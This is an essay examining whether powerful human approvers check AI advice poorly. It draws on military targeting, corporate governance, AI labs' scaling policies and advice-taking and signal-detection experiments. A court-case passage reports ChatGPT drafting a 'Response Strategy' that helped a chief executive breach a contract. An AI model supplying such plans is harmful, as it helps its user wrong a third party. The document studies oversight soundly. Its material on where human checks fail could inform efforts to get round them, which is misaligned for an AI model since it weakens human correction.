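# Does holding power make human overseers worse at checking AI advice?

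## When the most senior person approves what an AI recommends

Many organisations now let AI systems write assessments, rank options and propose actions, but require a person to approve the output before it takes effect. This arrangement is usually called a human in the loop. The approver is often the most senior person present, such as a commander, chief physician or chief executive. Psychologists have reported that power makes people more confident and less inclined to use advice. If this also applies to advice from machines, and to people with real authority, organisations may be giving the final check to someone poorly placed to perform it.

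Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), drawing on the journalist Shashank Joshi, describes how a military headquarters chooses targets. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and lists of buildings, such as schools, that nobody may strike. A specialist matches targets to munitions, a lawyer tells the commander what the various strikes would entail, and other staff turn the result into a war plan and then into orders for the units that fly. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, an AI-enabled platform called Maven Smart System now does part of this work. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen, describes what a user sees. AI models draw a yellow box around a possible target in live video, an algorithm proposes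 and ranks the forces that could hit it, and the user can order the strike from the same screen.

The commander can approve or reject what this process produces, and nobody else in the headquarters outranks him. But to check it, he would need to know things that may not appear on any screen. In the 2026 war with Iran, an American missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab, by Defense One's count. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had belonged to the military base next door until a fence separated them some time between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, and the school became a target. The case illustrates the kind of error an approver has to catch, but it is not evidence about rank, because the fault lay in old data and the public accounts do not establish what the approver saw.

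Companies have a less visible version of the same problem. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive approves it. Even though everyone has done their job competently, the assumptions, doubts and dissent in the original can be lost along the way. Hill calls this "qualification attrition". The paper is theoretical and reports no data, but it raises a difficulty for anyone studying senior approvers, because an executive may miss an error either because power has impaired her judgement or because the briefing omitted the information she needed to spot it.

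### Why organisations want a senior signature

The most senior person approves the recommendation partly because somebody has to answer for the decision. Hill observes that many people and systems can contribute to a judgement, but only a few people have the right to commit the organisation and the duty to explain that commitment afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that responsibility can be attributed only if the system's behaviour can be traced to a human who understood it and could influence it. If the person who signs neither understood the behaviour nor could influence it, the signature gives the public a name but little accountability.

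AI companies have written senior approval into their own rules. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's experts draft a report on the risks of its models, and colleagues criticise the draft. The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. These two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally hear of the decision afterwards, but they must approve it when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other AI systems pose anyway.

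Some of the criticism now comes from an AI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether a draft risk report misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. In it, the model first noted the conflict of interest in a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It then called the section candid and largely faithful, and made three criticisms, which Anthropic published. Under the policy's wording, a review like this counts as internal feedback and goes to the chief executive, who then has to judge whether the criticisms are right and whether the model missed any.

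OpenAI's arrangement is similar. A Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards on a powerful model and may recommend approval, more testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group's guidance goes to the company's leadership for a final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. Both companies give the final decision to their top leaders, though on paper neither makes its chief executive the only check.

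Organisations also want an approver who can block a recommendation. A junior checker may spot an error but lack the authority to act on it, or be afraid to use that authority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore includes among its conditions for real oversight that overriding the system should not harm the overseer's career. The most senior person present comes closest to meeting that condition, since nobody in the room can punish her.

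Officials also use human approval to reassure the public. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI could turn hours or days of work into seconds, as DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reported. The United States and China expressed a similar wish in 2024, when they agreed in a joint statement that AI should have no authority to launch nuclear weapons. Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026) suggests that people who find this comforting have in mind someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's missile warning to be false. Petrov had superiors and decided not to alert them, so his story supports having a human check but is not evidence for giving that check to the most senior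 person.

### Power and its neighbours

A senior approver may have power without feeling powerful, although everyday speech blurs the two. Power is control over resources or outcomes that other people care about, including money, promotion, information and approval. In *When, why, and how do powerholders "feel the power"?*, Tost (2015) distinguishes it from the sense of power, a person's feeling of being able to influence others. Researchers have often assumed that a powerful position reliably produces this feeling. Tost doubts it, citing studies of people who hold power but feel powerless, and evidence that some people feel powerful whatever their position.

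Status is the respect a person receives from others. Tost shows how it differs from power with an example of two teammates, Pat and Sandy. Pat has high status and gives Sandy an order that Sandy does not want to follow. Pat's status gives Pat power over Sandy only if Sandy wants Pat's approval, or the approval of a team that looks up to Pat, because Pat then controls something Sandy values.

Authority is the formal right to make or overturn a decision. Tost remarks that a role with no control over resources is a "mere title", so a person can have authority without power. Seniority is a person's place in a hierarchy, and expertise is knowledge and skill in the matter to be decided. Seniority and expertise usually grow together over a career, but promotion also moves people away from the work they once knew best.

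| Pair | A case that separates them |
|---|---|
| Power and sense of power | A hospital director controls every department's budget and feels that the departments ignore her |
| Power and status | Nobody respects the payroll manager, who can hold up everyone's expenses |
| Status and authority | A minister consults an admired adviser who has no right to decide anything |
| Authority and power | A ceremonial president signs every law and could not in practice refuse one |
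| Seniority and authority | A night controller may halt a train; the director visiting the control room may not |
| Authority and expertise | A new minister may license a technology that she has never studied |
| Seniority and expertise | A chief physician trained in surgery looks at a scan of a kind that a junior radiologist reads daily |

These distinctions matter because experimenters mostly vary power or people's sense of having it, while organisations tend to choose approvers by authority and seniority and hope they also have expertise.

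### Trusting the machine too much or too little

An approver can rely on an AI too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid and overlook errors it does not flag. Keating sees this bias in the case of a false, AI-assisted intelligence report about a Chinese ship's cargo. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes work, which it traces back to Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people began to discount an algorithm's advice after watching it make a few mistakes. Logg and colleagues also found algorithm appreciation, a preference for algorithmic over human judgement, which appears mainly in analytical and predictive tasks.

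Over-reliance means accepting wrong AI advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. One person can make both mistakes, even on the same day. Hill warns against taking the experiments as proof that executives always defer to AI or always reject it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that automation bias and over-reliance occur even when a person keeps formal authority. European law already calls for overseers to stay aware of this danger.

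### The worry, in five premises

The case against relying on a senior approver is rarely spelled out in full. It needs five claims:

1. Power raises people's confidence and lowers the weight they put on advice.
2. Power also lowers their ability to tell good advice from bad.
3. Both effects extend to advice from an AI.
4. They survive in real senior people, who have expertise, long experience and a heavy workload.
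5. Nobody below these people corrects the errors that result.

If all five are true, the most senior person should not be the only check on what an AI recommends.

Psychologists have studied the claim about confidence and advice most directly. Tost's review cites work by See and colleagues and by Tost, Gino and Larrick on the use of advice, and by Fast and colleagues on overconfidence, which means being surer of one's judgements than their accuracy warrants. This claim alone doesn't show that power makes people worse at checking AI advice, because a commander who dismisses whatever the machine proposes also dismisses its mistakes. To conclude that he is a bad checker, one must show that he is worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones.

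The laboratory result applies to a real headquarters only if the claims about AI and about real senior people both hold, and either could be false even if the other is true. People may treat a machine's advice quite differently from a colleague's, and thirty years in a profession may outweigh any effect a brief experiment produces. The argument also depends on the claim about subordinates, because a deputy who speaks up can point out what a commander has missed.

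The modest conclusion is that the senior person should stay in place, with another check added. One could accept this without believing anything about power, because any single checker will miss things. Power matters only if the same person, or an equally expert colleague, would check better with less of it.

A Delaware court case illustrates this worry, though imperfectly. Krafton, a South Korean games company, had bought the studio Unknown Worlds for $500 million, plus up to $250 million more if sales went well. In 2025 Krafton forecast that it would owe an extra $191.8 million, and its chief executive, Changhan Kim, wanted to avoid paying it. Vice Chancellor Will (2026), in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, found that a subordinate had warned Kim that firing the studio's leaders for cause would probably not remove the debt and could bring a lawsuit. Kim then consulted ChatGPT, which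 first answered that the payment would be difficult to cancel. It later produced a "Response Strategy" that included locking the studio out of its own publishing platform, and Krafton followed most of it over the next month. The court ruled that Krafton had breached the contract and gave the studio's chief executive his job back.

Kim asked for that strategy to serve an aim he already had, so nobody was relying on him as a neutral check. The case also fits the five claims less well than it first seems, because he set aside a person's warning and then acted on a machine's plan. If powerful people generally did this, they would rely on AI too much, whereas the research on power and advice suggests they would rely on it too little.

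### The case for the senior approver

Defenders of senior approval can accept that power has its temptations and still think the senior person is the best approver available, because she usually knows more. A chief physician, for example, has treated patients unlike any in the model's training data, and Hill accepts that experience of the context can supply information a model lacks. Hill adds that expertise does not make people generally immune to error, and that an executive's confidence is not in itself a reason to reject an accurate recommendation. But defenders only need to show that the senior person is a better approver than whoever else might sign, who may be just as confident and know less.

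The senior officer also has more to answer for. Tost argues that feeling powerful tends to make people feel responsible, and so more responsive to the views and needs of others. Tost's account suggests that psychology's usual methods of studying power may have hidden this link, and that the methods are partly why powerful people appear careless. This is a prediction drawn from existing research. If it is right, an officer who will have to explain a strike may examine it more carefully than a deputy who won't.

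The most senior person may also be the only one free to reject the AI's recommendation. An analyst who overrules a system that the organisation has bought, praised and built its schedule around takes a personal risk, and adding more analysts does not remove it. A defender of senior approval would say that a check is a formality if the people performing it are not free to say no, however good they are at spotting errors.

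The skill to check an AI's advice and the authority to reject it may not have to come from the same person. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for describing human oversight, separately lists the overseer's abilities, discretion, responsibilities and place in the hierarchy. Its example is a hiring manager who is trained both to judge applicants and to read the AI's suitability score, may ignore the score, and reports to a group leader. If the group leader approved hires instead, they might have more freedom to reject the AI's recommendation but might never have learned to read the score.

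## Taking advice and checking advice are different things

Someone who follows advice less is not necessarily worse at checking it, and researchers measure the two things in different ways.

### The judge-adviser experiment

Most laboratory research on advice uses a procedure that Sniezek and Buckley introduced, as *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* recounts. One participant, the judge, makes a first estimate of some quantity, such as the distance between two cities. The judge then sees an estimate from an adviser, usually a stranger who is not in the room, and gives a final estimate. Researchers work out how far the judge moved:

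weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a hospital manager expects 400 emergency patients next week. An AI forecasts 600, and she revises her estimate to 460. Her weight on the advice is (460 − 400) / (600 − 400) = 0.3, because she moved her estimate 30% of the way to the AI's forecast. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the forecast and 1 if she had adopted it.

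*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way toward the adviser's estimate when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. If two estimates are independent and about equally good, moving halfway usually gives the better answer, so people tend to move too little, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. The age, gender and culture of the person receiving the advice made no detectable difference. Descriptions of advisers can be wrong, and Bailey and colleagues warn that people lose accuracy when they mistake good advice for bad or bad advice for good.

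Researchers have applied nearly the same method to AI advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made a prediction about a person from a profile, rated their own confidence, read an AI's prediction and explanation, and then decided again. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment with 69 participants, in which the weight on advice was 0.41 for a personal AI assistant and 0.44 for a human expert.

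The formula divides by zero if the adviser agrees with the judge, and if they nearly agree, a tiny revision can produce a very large weight. The forecasting experiment therefore left out gaps below five units and cut off weights below 0 or above 1. An average weight can also hide what people did. An average of 0.3 could mean that everybody moved 30% of the way to the advice, or that three people in ten adopted it and the rest ignored it. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed more than 100,000 judgements from 49 studies and modelled separately whether people ignored the advice, adopted it or compromised. Compromise was the most common choice overall, but in some studies people ignored the advice more often than they compromised.

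Approvers usually face the second kind of choice, since a commander cannot approve 30% of a strike. They also tend to see the AI's answer before forming their own. In the experiment, the judge commits to an estimate first, so the researcher can measure how far the advice moves it. An executive who opens a finished recommendation may never form her own estimate. If she doesn't, her weight on the advice is undefined, even though the AI may have influenced her a great deal.

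### When a low weight helps

The manager's weight of 0.3 doesn't show whether she used the forecast well. If 580 patients arrive, her estimate of 460 is 120 too low, while the forecast was only 20 too high, so she relied on the AI too little. If 420 arrive, she is 40 too high but the forecast was 180 too high, so she avoided most of its error by giving it little weight.

When advice is always good, giving it little weight can only be a mistake. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave people a series of personal finance decisions with AI advice that was always appropriate. Participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right. Those who considered themselves experts accepted less of the advice as the rounds went on, and so missed help that would have improved their decisions. If the AI had been unreliable,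 their growing reluctance might have been mistaken for careful checking.

People respond to the quality of advice to some extent. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* cites evidence that they use good advice more than bad, but also that they use paid advice more than free advice of the same quality. The second finding suggests that people can give advice more weight for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. Checking depends on the difference between how people treat good and bad advice, and an average over both kinds hides that difference. See and colleagues reported that powerful people give advice less weight, but that result alone is compatible with better, worse or unchanged checking.

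### Discrimination and threshold

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well people tell cases apart and how readily they flag a problem. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. In the theory, each output arouses some suspicion in the checker. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but some right ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine, so the two groups overlap. The checker's threshold is the amount of suspicion above which she rejects an output.

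Discrimination is how far apart the two groups lie. The usual measure, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between their averages in units of their spread, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines it. A researcher can calculate it from two rates:

d′ = z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of right outputs rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A checker who rejects wrong and right outputs equally often has a d′ of 0, whether she rejects nearly everything or almost nothing. The formula simplifies by assuming that the checker's suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for wrong and right outputs.

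A checker who lowers her threshold for rejecting outputs catches more wrong ones but also rejects more right ones. She can do this at will, but to raise her d′ (her ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones) she needs something else, such as knowledge of the subject, time to examine the output, or information that the briefing left out.

### Four checkers

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are wrong. Checker A rejects 60% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones. Since z(60%) is about 0.25 and z(10%) is about −1.28, A's d′ is about 1.53. B and C have the same d′, so they are as good as A at telling wrong from right, but B is more suspicious than A and C is more trusting. D rejects right outputs as often as A does, but its d′ is only 0.8.

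| Checker | d′ | Wrong outputs rejected (of 100) | Right outputs rejected (of 900) | Errors left, counted equally | Cost if a missed error counts as ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| A | 1.53 | 60 | 90 | 130 | 490 |
| B, more suspicious | 1.53 | about 80.5 | 225 | about 245 | about 420 |
| C, more trusting | 1.53 | about 21.5 | 9 | about 88 | about 794 |
| D, less able to tell | 0.8 | about 31.5 | 90 | about 159 | about 775 |

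The errors that remain after checking are the wrong outputs the checker accepts plus the right ones it rejects. If both count equally, A, B and D all do worse than having no checker. A stops 60 errors but makes 90 new ones. Only C does better than the unchecked AI, and it does so by almost always agreeing with the AI.

High-stakes decisions are seldom like that, because letting a wrong strike or a wrong dose through is usually far worse than delaying a right one. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a wrongful rejection, every checker is better than none and B is the best of the four. C falls from first place to last without judging any differently. C now ranks slightly below D, who is much worse at telling wrong from right. An organisation that looked only at results might replace C before D, although C could do as well as B by becoming more suspicious.

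Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give a formula for the best threshold. If correct decisions carry no extra reward, it comes to this:

β = (share of outputs that are right / share that are wrong) × (cost of a wrongful rejection / cost of a missed error)

The checker should reject an output when what she sees is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. In the example, β is 9 when missing a wrong output is as bad as rejecting a right one, and 0.9 when it is ten times as bad. C rejects at a ratio of about 11 and B at about 0.87, so C is close to ideal for the first situation and B for the second. Changing the threshold wouldn't fix D's problem, because even the best threshold for the second situation would leave D with a weighted error total of about 650, compared with B's 420.

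If power merely makes an approver discount what the AI proposes, it turns someone like A into someone like B, and the organisation benefits where missed errors do serious damage. Power makes the person worse at checking itself only if it turns A into D. A count of rejections would hardly reveal this, because A rejects 150 outputs and D about 122, so D might just look a little more trusting. To find out which change happens, researchers have to give powerful and less powerful people the same mixture of right and wrong outputs and record what they do with each.

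The best threshold also changes as AI improves. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong and a missed error still does ten times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. The total harm is then 100 with no checking, 139 with A, about 267 with B and about 88 with the trusting C. An approver who learned suspicion from a worse system can do damage with a better one, unless missed errors are so harmful that the extra rejections are still worthwhile. When a decision could kill people, a missed error may be far more than ten times as harmful as a wrongful rejection.

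Peh and colleagues point out that a test that counts only the errors approvers catch rewards suspicion, because somebody who rejected everything would get full marks. They recommend mixing true but surprising statements with the false ones, so that people also have to recognise when to accept the AI's work.

### Doubt, verification and reliance

Two approvers with the same low d′ may fail at different steps. One never suspects an error, while the other does but checks an out-of-date source that confirms the wrong answer. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separate doubt, which they call skepticism, from verification and reliance. Doubt is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification is comparing it with another source, which may not expose an error. Reliance is letting the answer affect the decision. A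 busy chief physician can doubt a recommendation and sign it anyway, or reject it without finding a specific fault.

Researchers mostly study the last step, reliance. All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate examine it, while six examine verification and two examine doubt. When people rely less on an AI after a warning, researchers often infer that the warning made them doubtful, but few have measured the doubt. The review also found that explanations can make people accept both right and wrong answers more often, which is a change of threshold in the terms used above. Citing sources tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, and telling people where a system tends to fail seemed promising, but general warnings that AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects.

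Merely having access to AI advice can make people less willing to admit ignorance. In an experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice suspended judgement less often, by about 16 percentage points, and their accuracy fell by about 18 points, yet they became much more confident. Raising the stakes dampened the rise in confidence but did not detectably reduce the loss of accuracy. This is some evidence against expecting a weighty decision to make an approver careful, though participants in an experiment have far less to lose than a commander or a chief executive.

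*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes several measures of reliance. The simplest is how often a person's final answer agrees with the AI's, but this includes cases where the person would have given the same answer anyway. The "switch fraction" is how often people abandon their own answer for the AI's. Neither measure separates useful reliance from harmful reliance unless researchers split the cases by whether the AI was right. They can then report separate rates of over-reliance and under-reliance, and calculate d′ from those two rates alone.

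When the advice comes from a language model, even measuring whether someone took it is difficult. An executive may spend an hour questioning a chatbot, keep its general direction, correct two wrong figures and miss a third, which leaves a researcher no single moment of acceptance to record. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking how people edit an output and whether they open its sources, and planting errors in controlled studies. These methods suit a long risk assessment better than a yes-or-no measure, but somebody still has to decide how many errors the assessment contains and how much each one matters.

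### How often people catch wrong outputs

People and AI working together often do worse than the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, update their 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI. In the 2024 analysis, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 standard deviations short of the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes, and the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction.

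The gap remains with generative AI. In the 2026 update, which covers 420 papers on such systems and hardly overlaps with the earlier set, people working with AI have an advantage of 0.53 over people alone and a shortfall of 0.35 against the better of the person or the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked small samples by hand. The shortfall rests on only 171 comparisons, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself, and results varied widely between studies. Many of the tasks were also unlike approval. Still, an organisation needs the comparison with the AI alone before it decides that an approver helps, just as the example of the four checkers needed a row with no checker.

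Meta-analyses of overall performance can't show whether people fall short because they discriminate poorly or because their threshold is in the wrong place. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found both problems in *Beyond AI advice*, a reanalysis of more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on matters ranging from skin cancer and colonoscopy to deepfakes and rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time, and people initially disagreed with it in about a third of cases. When the AI was wrong and they had been right, they kept their own answer 80% of the time, but they also kept it 66% of the time when the AI was right and they were wrong. Put into the formula, these averages give a d′ of only about 0.43 in cases of disagreement.

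The 80% figure also leaves out cases in which the person and the AI made the same mistake. People had little reason to look again when the AI agreed with them. When these cases are included, the averages imply that people resisted fewer than half of the AI's wrong answers.

The remedy differed between tasks. In judging whether hotel reviews were fake, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so people could have improved a great deal just by following the AI more often. In judging whether book reviews were positive or negative, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and people's threshold was already close to neutral. Berger and colleagues calculate that a large improvement on this task would have required much better discrimination.

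Experts can do better under favourable conditions. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 teaching videos, first alone and then after seeing an AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of those scores to be wrong by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the raters the AI could be wrong, but did not mention the planted errors. The raters' agreement with the AI separated 26 planted errors from 80 correct scores with an accuracy of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the raters' suspicion followed the bell curves described above, this corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0, between D and A.

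These raters had advantages that many approvers lack. They had formed their own opinions first, they had been told to verify, and they could find every planted error by watching the video, because Dong and colleagues had removed any that required outside knowledge. Dong and colleagues would probably have removed an error like the outdated record behind the strike on the school in Minab.

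## Experiments on power and the use of other people's advice

The studies of how well people catch AI errors did not compare powerful people with less powerful ones. Psychologists who have made that comparison mostly measured how far people move toward somebody else's estimate. *How Power Affects People*, a review by Guinote (2017), cites two papers for the finding that powerful people take less advice. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, by See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), reports a workplace survey and three estimation studies. *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*, by Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), reports four experiments. In all eight studies, participants believed the advice came from people.

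### Feeling powerful and moving less

See and colleagues surveyed 208 people who were about to start a business degree, most of whom still worked full-time. On average, they were 28 and had about seven people reporting to them, so few can have been senior executives. Each rated their own confidence and power, including their say over pay, hiring and firing. About four coworkers per person, excluding bosses and subordinates, then rated how much that person reconsidered decisions and took colleagues' opinions into account.

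People who reported more power were rated slightly lower on taking advice, but the correlation (−.09) was too weak to distinguish from chance in a group of this size. The link became statistically significant after See and colleagues adjusted for gender, how long the coworkers had known the person, and whether they considered the person a good leader. After these adjustments, people one standard deviation higher in power were rated 0.12 standard deviations lower on taking advice (β = −.12, p = .03). The p value is the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if there were none, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below .05.

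The adjustment for leadership is debatable. See and colleagues made it because people tend to give a colleague they admire high ratings on everything. But suppose coworkers call someone a good leader either because she listens or because she has a powerful job. Among people with the same leadership rating, those with less power will tend to be better listeners, even if power has no effect on listening. The published correlations imply that the figure would have stayed at about −.09 without this adjustment. The survey is therefore weak evidence, although it is the only one of the eight studies that looked at behaviour at work.

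The link was stronger in a study of 63 undergraduates. They estimated the tuition fees of seven American universities, saw another student's estimates and could then revise their own. They also rated their sense of power by agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "I can get others to do what I want". Those who felt more powerful gave the advice less weight (β = −.32, p = .009). They were also more confident in their first estimates, although those estimates were no more accurate. People who feel powerful may differ from others in many ways, so this result cannot show that feeling powerful caused them to discount the advice.

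To test whether power itself changes how people use advice, See and colleagues used power priming, a technique for making people feel powerful in an experiment. Researchers dispute how well power-priming results replicate. The team showed 254 adults photographs of three jars of coins and asked how much money each jar held. The participants then spent two minutes writing about a time when they had power, a time when they lacked it, or their recent meals. Finally, they saw another person's estimates and could change their own.

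People who wrote about having power gave the advice an average weight of .19, compared with .26 for those who wrote about meals and .28 for those who wrote about lacking power. They also rated their confidence higher, at 4.32 out of 7 against 3.96 and 3.90, although their first estimates were no better. The other two groups hardly differed, which suggests that feeling powerful made people discount the advice, not that feeling powerless made them accept it.

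In practice the difference is modest. Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds $40 when it holds $60, and the adviser gives the right answer. The person's final estimate would be $43.80 with the powerful group's average weight on advice and $45.60 with the powerless group's, both much too low.

### What the discounting cost

In the tuition study and the coin study, participants thought they were seeing a peer's estimates, but See and colleagues had given them the true answers, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars or the nearest dollar. Giving this advice little weight could therefore only make people less accurate. See and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that these two studies cannot show how power affects accuracy, but the abstract does not mention that the advice was always correct.

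In their last study, which used advice of varying quality, 126 undergraduates estimated tuition fees, wrote for five minutes about having or lacking power, and then saw estimates drawn at random from those of earlier students. The powerful group gave this advice a weight of .19 and the powerless group .25 (p = .037). The study had no neutral group, so it can't show whether power lowered the weight or powerlessness raised it.

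The powerful group's final estimates were off by $10,015 on average, and the powerless group's by $8,748. See and colleagues report in the abstract that powerful participants were less accurate, and in the discussion they refer to "significantly less accurate final judgments". But the p value was .086, so a gap at least this large would arise about nine times in a hundred if power had no effect. The result is suggestive evidence that power harms accuracy, but it is weaker than their wording implies.

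A second comparison gave a clearer result. See and colleagues calculated the error each person would have made by always averaging their own estimate with the adviser's, a sensible strategy when both are students at the same university. The powerless group's average error was $498 above that benchmark, and the powerful group's was $1,542 above it (p = .013). Participants also overestimated how many of their seven answers were within $2,000 of the truth, by an average of 2.8 answers in the powerful group and 2.1 in the powerless group.

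The accuracy gap of $1,267 is surprisingly large, given that the powerless group moved only about six percentage points further toward the advice. If that difference were the same for every university and explained the whole gap, the advisers' estimates would have had to be more than $21,000 away from the participants' own on average, always in the right direction. That is implausible, because first estimates in the earlier tuition study were only about $9,100 off on average. The powerless group may have started with somewhat better estimates by chance, or they may have moved furthest when the advice was most helpful, which would mean they were better at recognising good advice.

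None of See and colleagues' four studies measured the second possibility, that powerful people are worse at telling good advice from bad, which is the one that matters for checking AI. The advice in the last study varied in accuracy, so they could have compared the weight each group gave to more and less accurate estimates, but they reported only an average weight across all the advice. The results therefore don't show whether power makes someone more like the suspicious Checker B or the undiscerning Checker D.

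The experiments also differ from approval in ways that See and colleagues list as open questions. They wondered whether the result would hold for yes-or-no decisions, and what would happen if the adviser and the person advised differed in status. They also suggested that power might matter less if people saw the advice first, as approvers usually do, because they would not yet have their own estimate to feel confident about. If so, a powerful approver may follow the AI about as closely as anyone else.

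### Advice from experts

Tost and colleagues told participants different things about their adviser to test whether a powerful person who ignores an amateur would still listen to an expert. Participants estimated the weight of people in photographs or the value of coins in jars, and earned $1 for each estimate that was close enough. Everyone made estimates before and after seeing the advice. In the first three experiments, some participants wrote about having power over someone, and others wrote about someone having power over them. The first and third experiments also had a neutral group.

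The first experiment, with 107 students, described the adviser simply as an earlier participant. The second, with 132, told some students that the adviser had practised ten times and learned from feedback. In the third, with 199, the adviser had supposedly been either among the top 5% of performers or exactly average, although the paper calls the average performer a novice. Tost and colleagues counted how often people ignored the advice completely:

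| Experiment and adviser | High power | Neutral | Low power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: an earlier participant | 65.6% | 34.2% | 25.7% |
| 2: without practice | 67.7% | no such group | 23.3% |
| 2: with practice | 75.5% | no such group | 9.4% |
| 3: average performer | 53.3% | not given | 31.0% |
| 3: top 5% of performers | 56.0% | not given | 6.7% |

People who felt powerless listened more when they thought the adviser was skilled, while people who felt powerful listened about equally either way. This is the closest either paper comes to showing that power makes people worse at telling good advice from bad. If powerful people cannot tell experts from novices, they may also be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones.

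That conclusion does not follow, because Tost and colleagues changed the description of the adviser and not the advice. The supposed experts gave the same estimates as the supposed novices, so their advice was no more accurate. Participants who moved their estimates further toward an expert's advice were responding to a credential. Credentials are usually worth considering, and powerful people who ignore them lose useful information. But an approver who checks the output of a single AI system sees the same credential every time. She has to find the few wrong outputs among many right ones, and a description of the system's average performance does not identify them.

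The comparison with powerless people also exaggerates the effect of power. Powerless participants replaced their own estimate with the practised adviser's in 50% of cases in the second experiment, and with the top performer's in 34.7% of cases in the third. If the adviser had been less reliable, this would often have been over-reliance. An organisation choosing between a senior approver and an ordinary colleague would learn more from the neutral group. In the third experiment, the neutral group seemed to give experts more weight than average performers, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

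Tost and colleagues found much larger effects of power than See and colleagues did. In their coin experiment, powerful participants gave the advice a weight of .14 and powerless ones .63, a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations. In See and colleagues' coin experiment, the difference was about 0.4 standard deviations. The powerful groups behaved alike in the two experiments, so most of the discrepancy comes from the powerless groups, who took advice more readily in Tost and colleagues' experiment. The participants and the advice differed, but nothing in the papers explains so large a gap. Harvard later found that Gino, one of Tost's coauthors, had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies.

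Tost and colleagues expected power to make people's final judgements worse, but they left that question to later research. The advice in their weight-estimation task was good, within 5% of the truth in the first experiment, so people had little to gain by being suspicious of it, as with See and colleagues' perfect adviser.

### Confidence and rivalry

Both papers explain the discounting partly by confidence. See and colleagues argue that power makes people surer of their own judgements, so they see less need for other people's. When they took confidence into account to test this, the link between power and use of advice shrank by about half in the last tuition study, from β = −.21 to −.11. In the coin study it shrank only from −.16 to −.14, so confidence explained little of the effect there. They also examined mood in one study and the habit of considering other people's viewpoints in another,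 and neither explained the results.

If confidence is the cause, a confident executive should discount advice from a consultant, a deputy and an AI about equally. The effect should be strongest after she has committed to an answer, and it should shrink if somebody shows her how often she has been wrong. See and colleagues suggest that organisations tackle the inflated confidence directly. Inflated confidence alone would make people generally reluctant to change their minds, whether the advice is good or bad.

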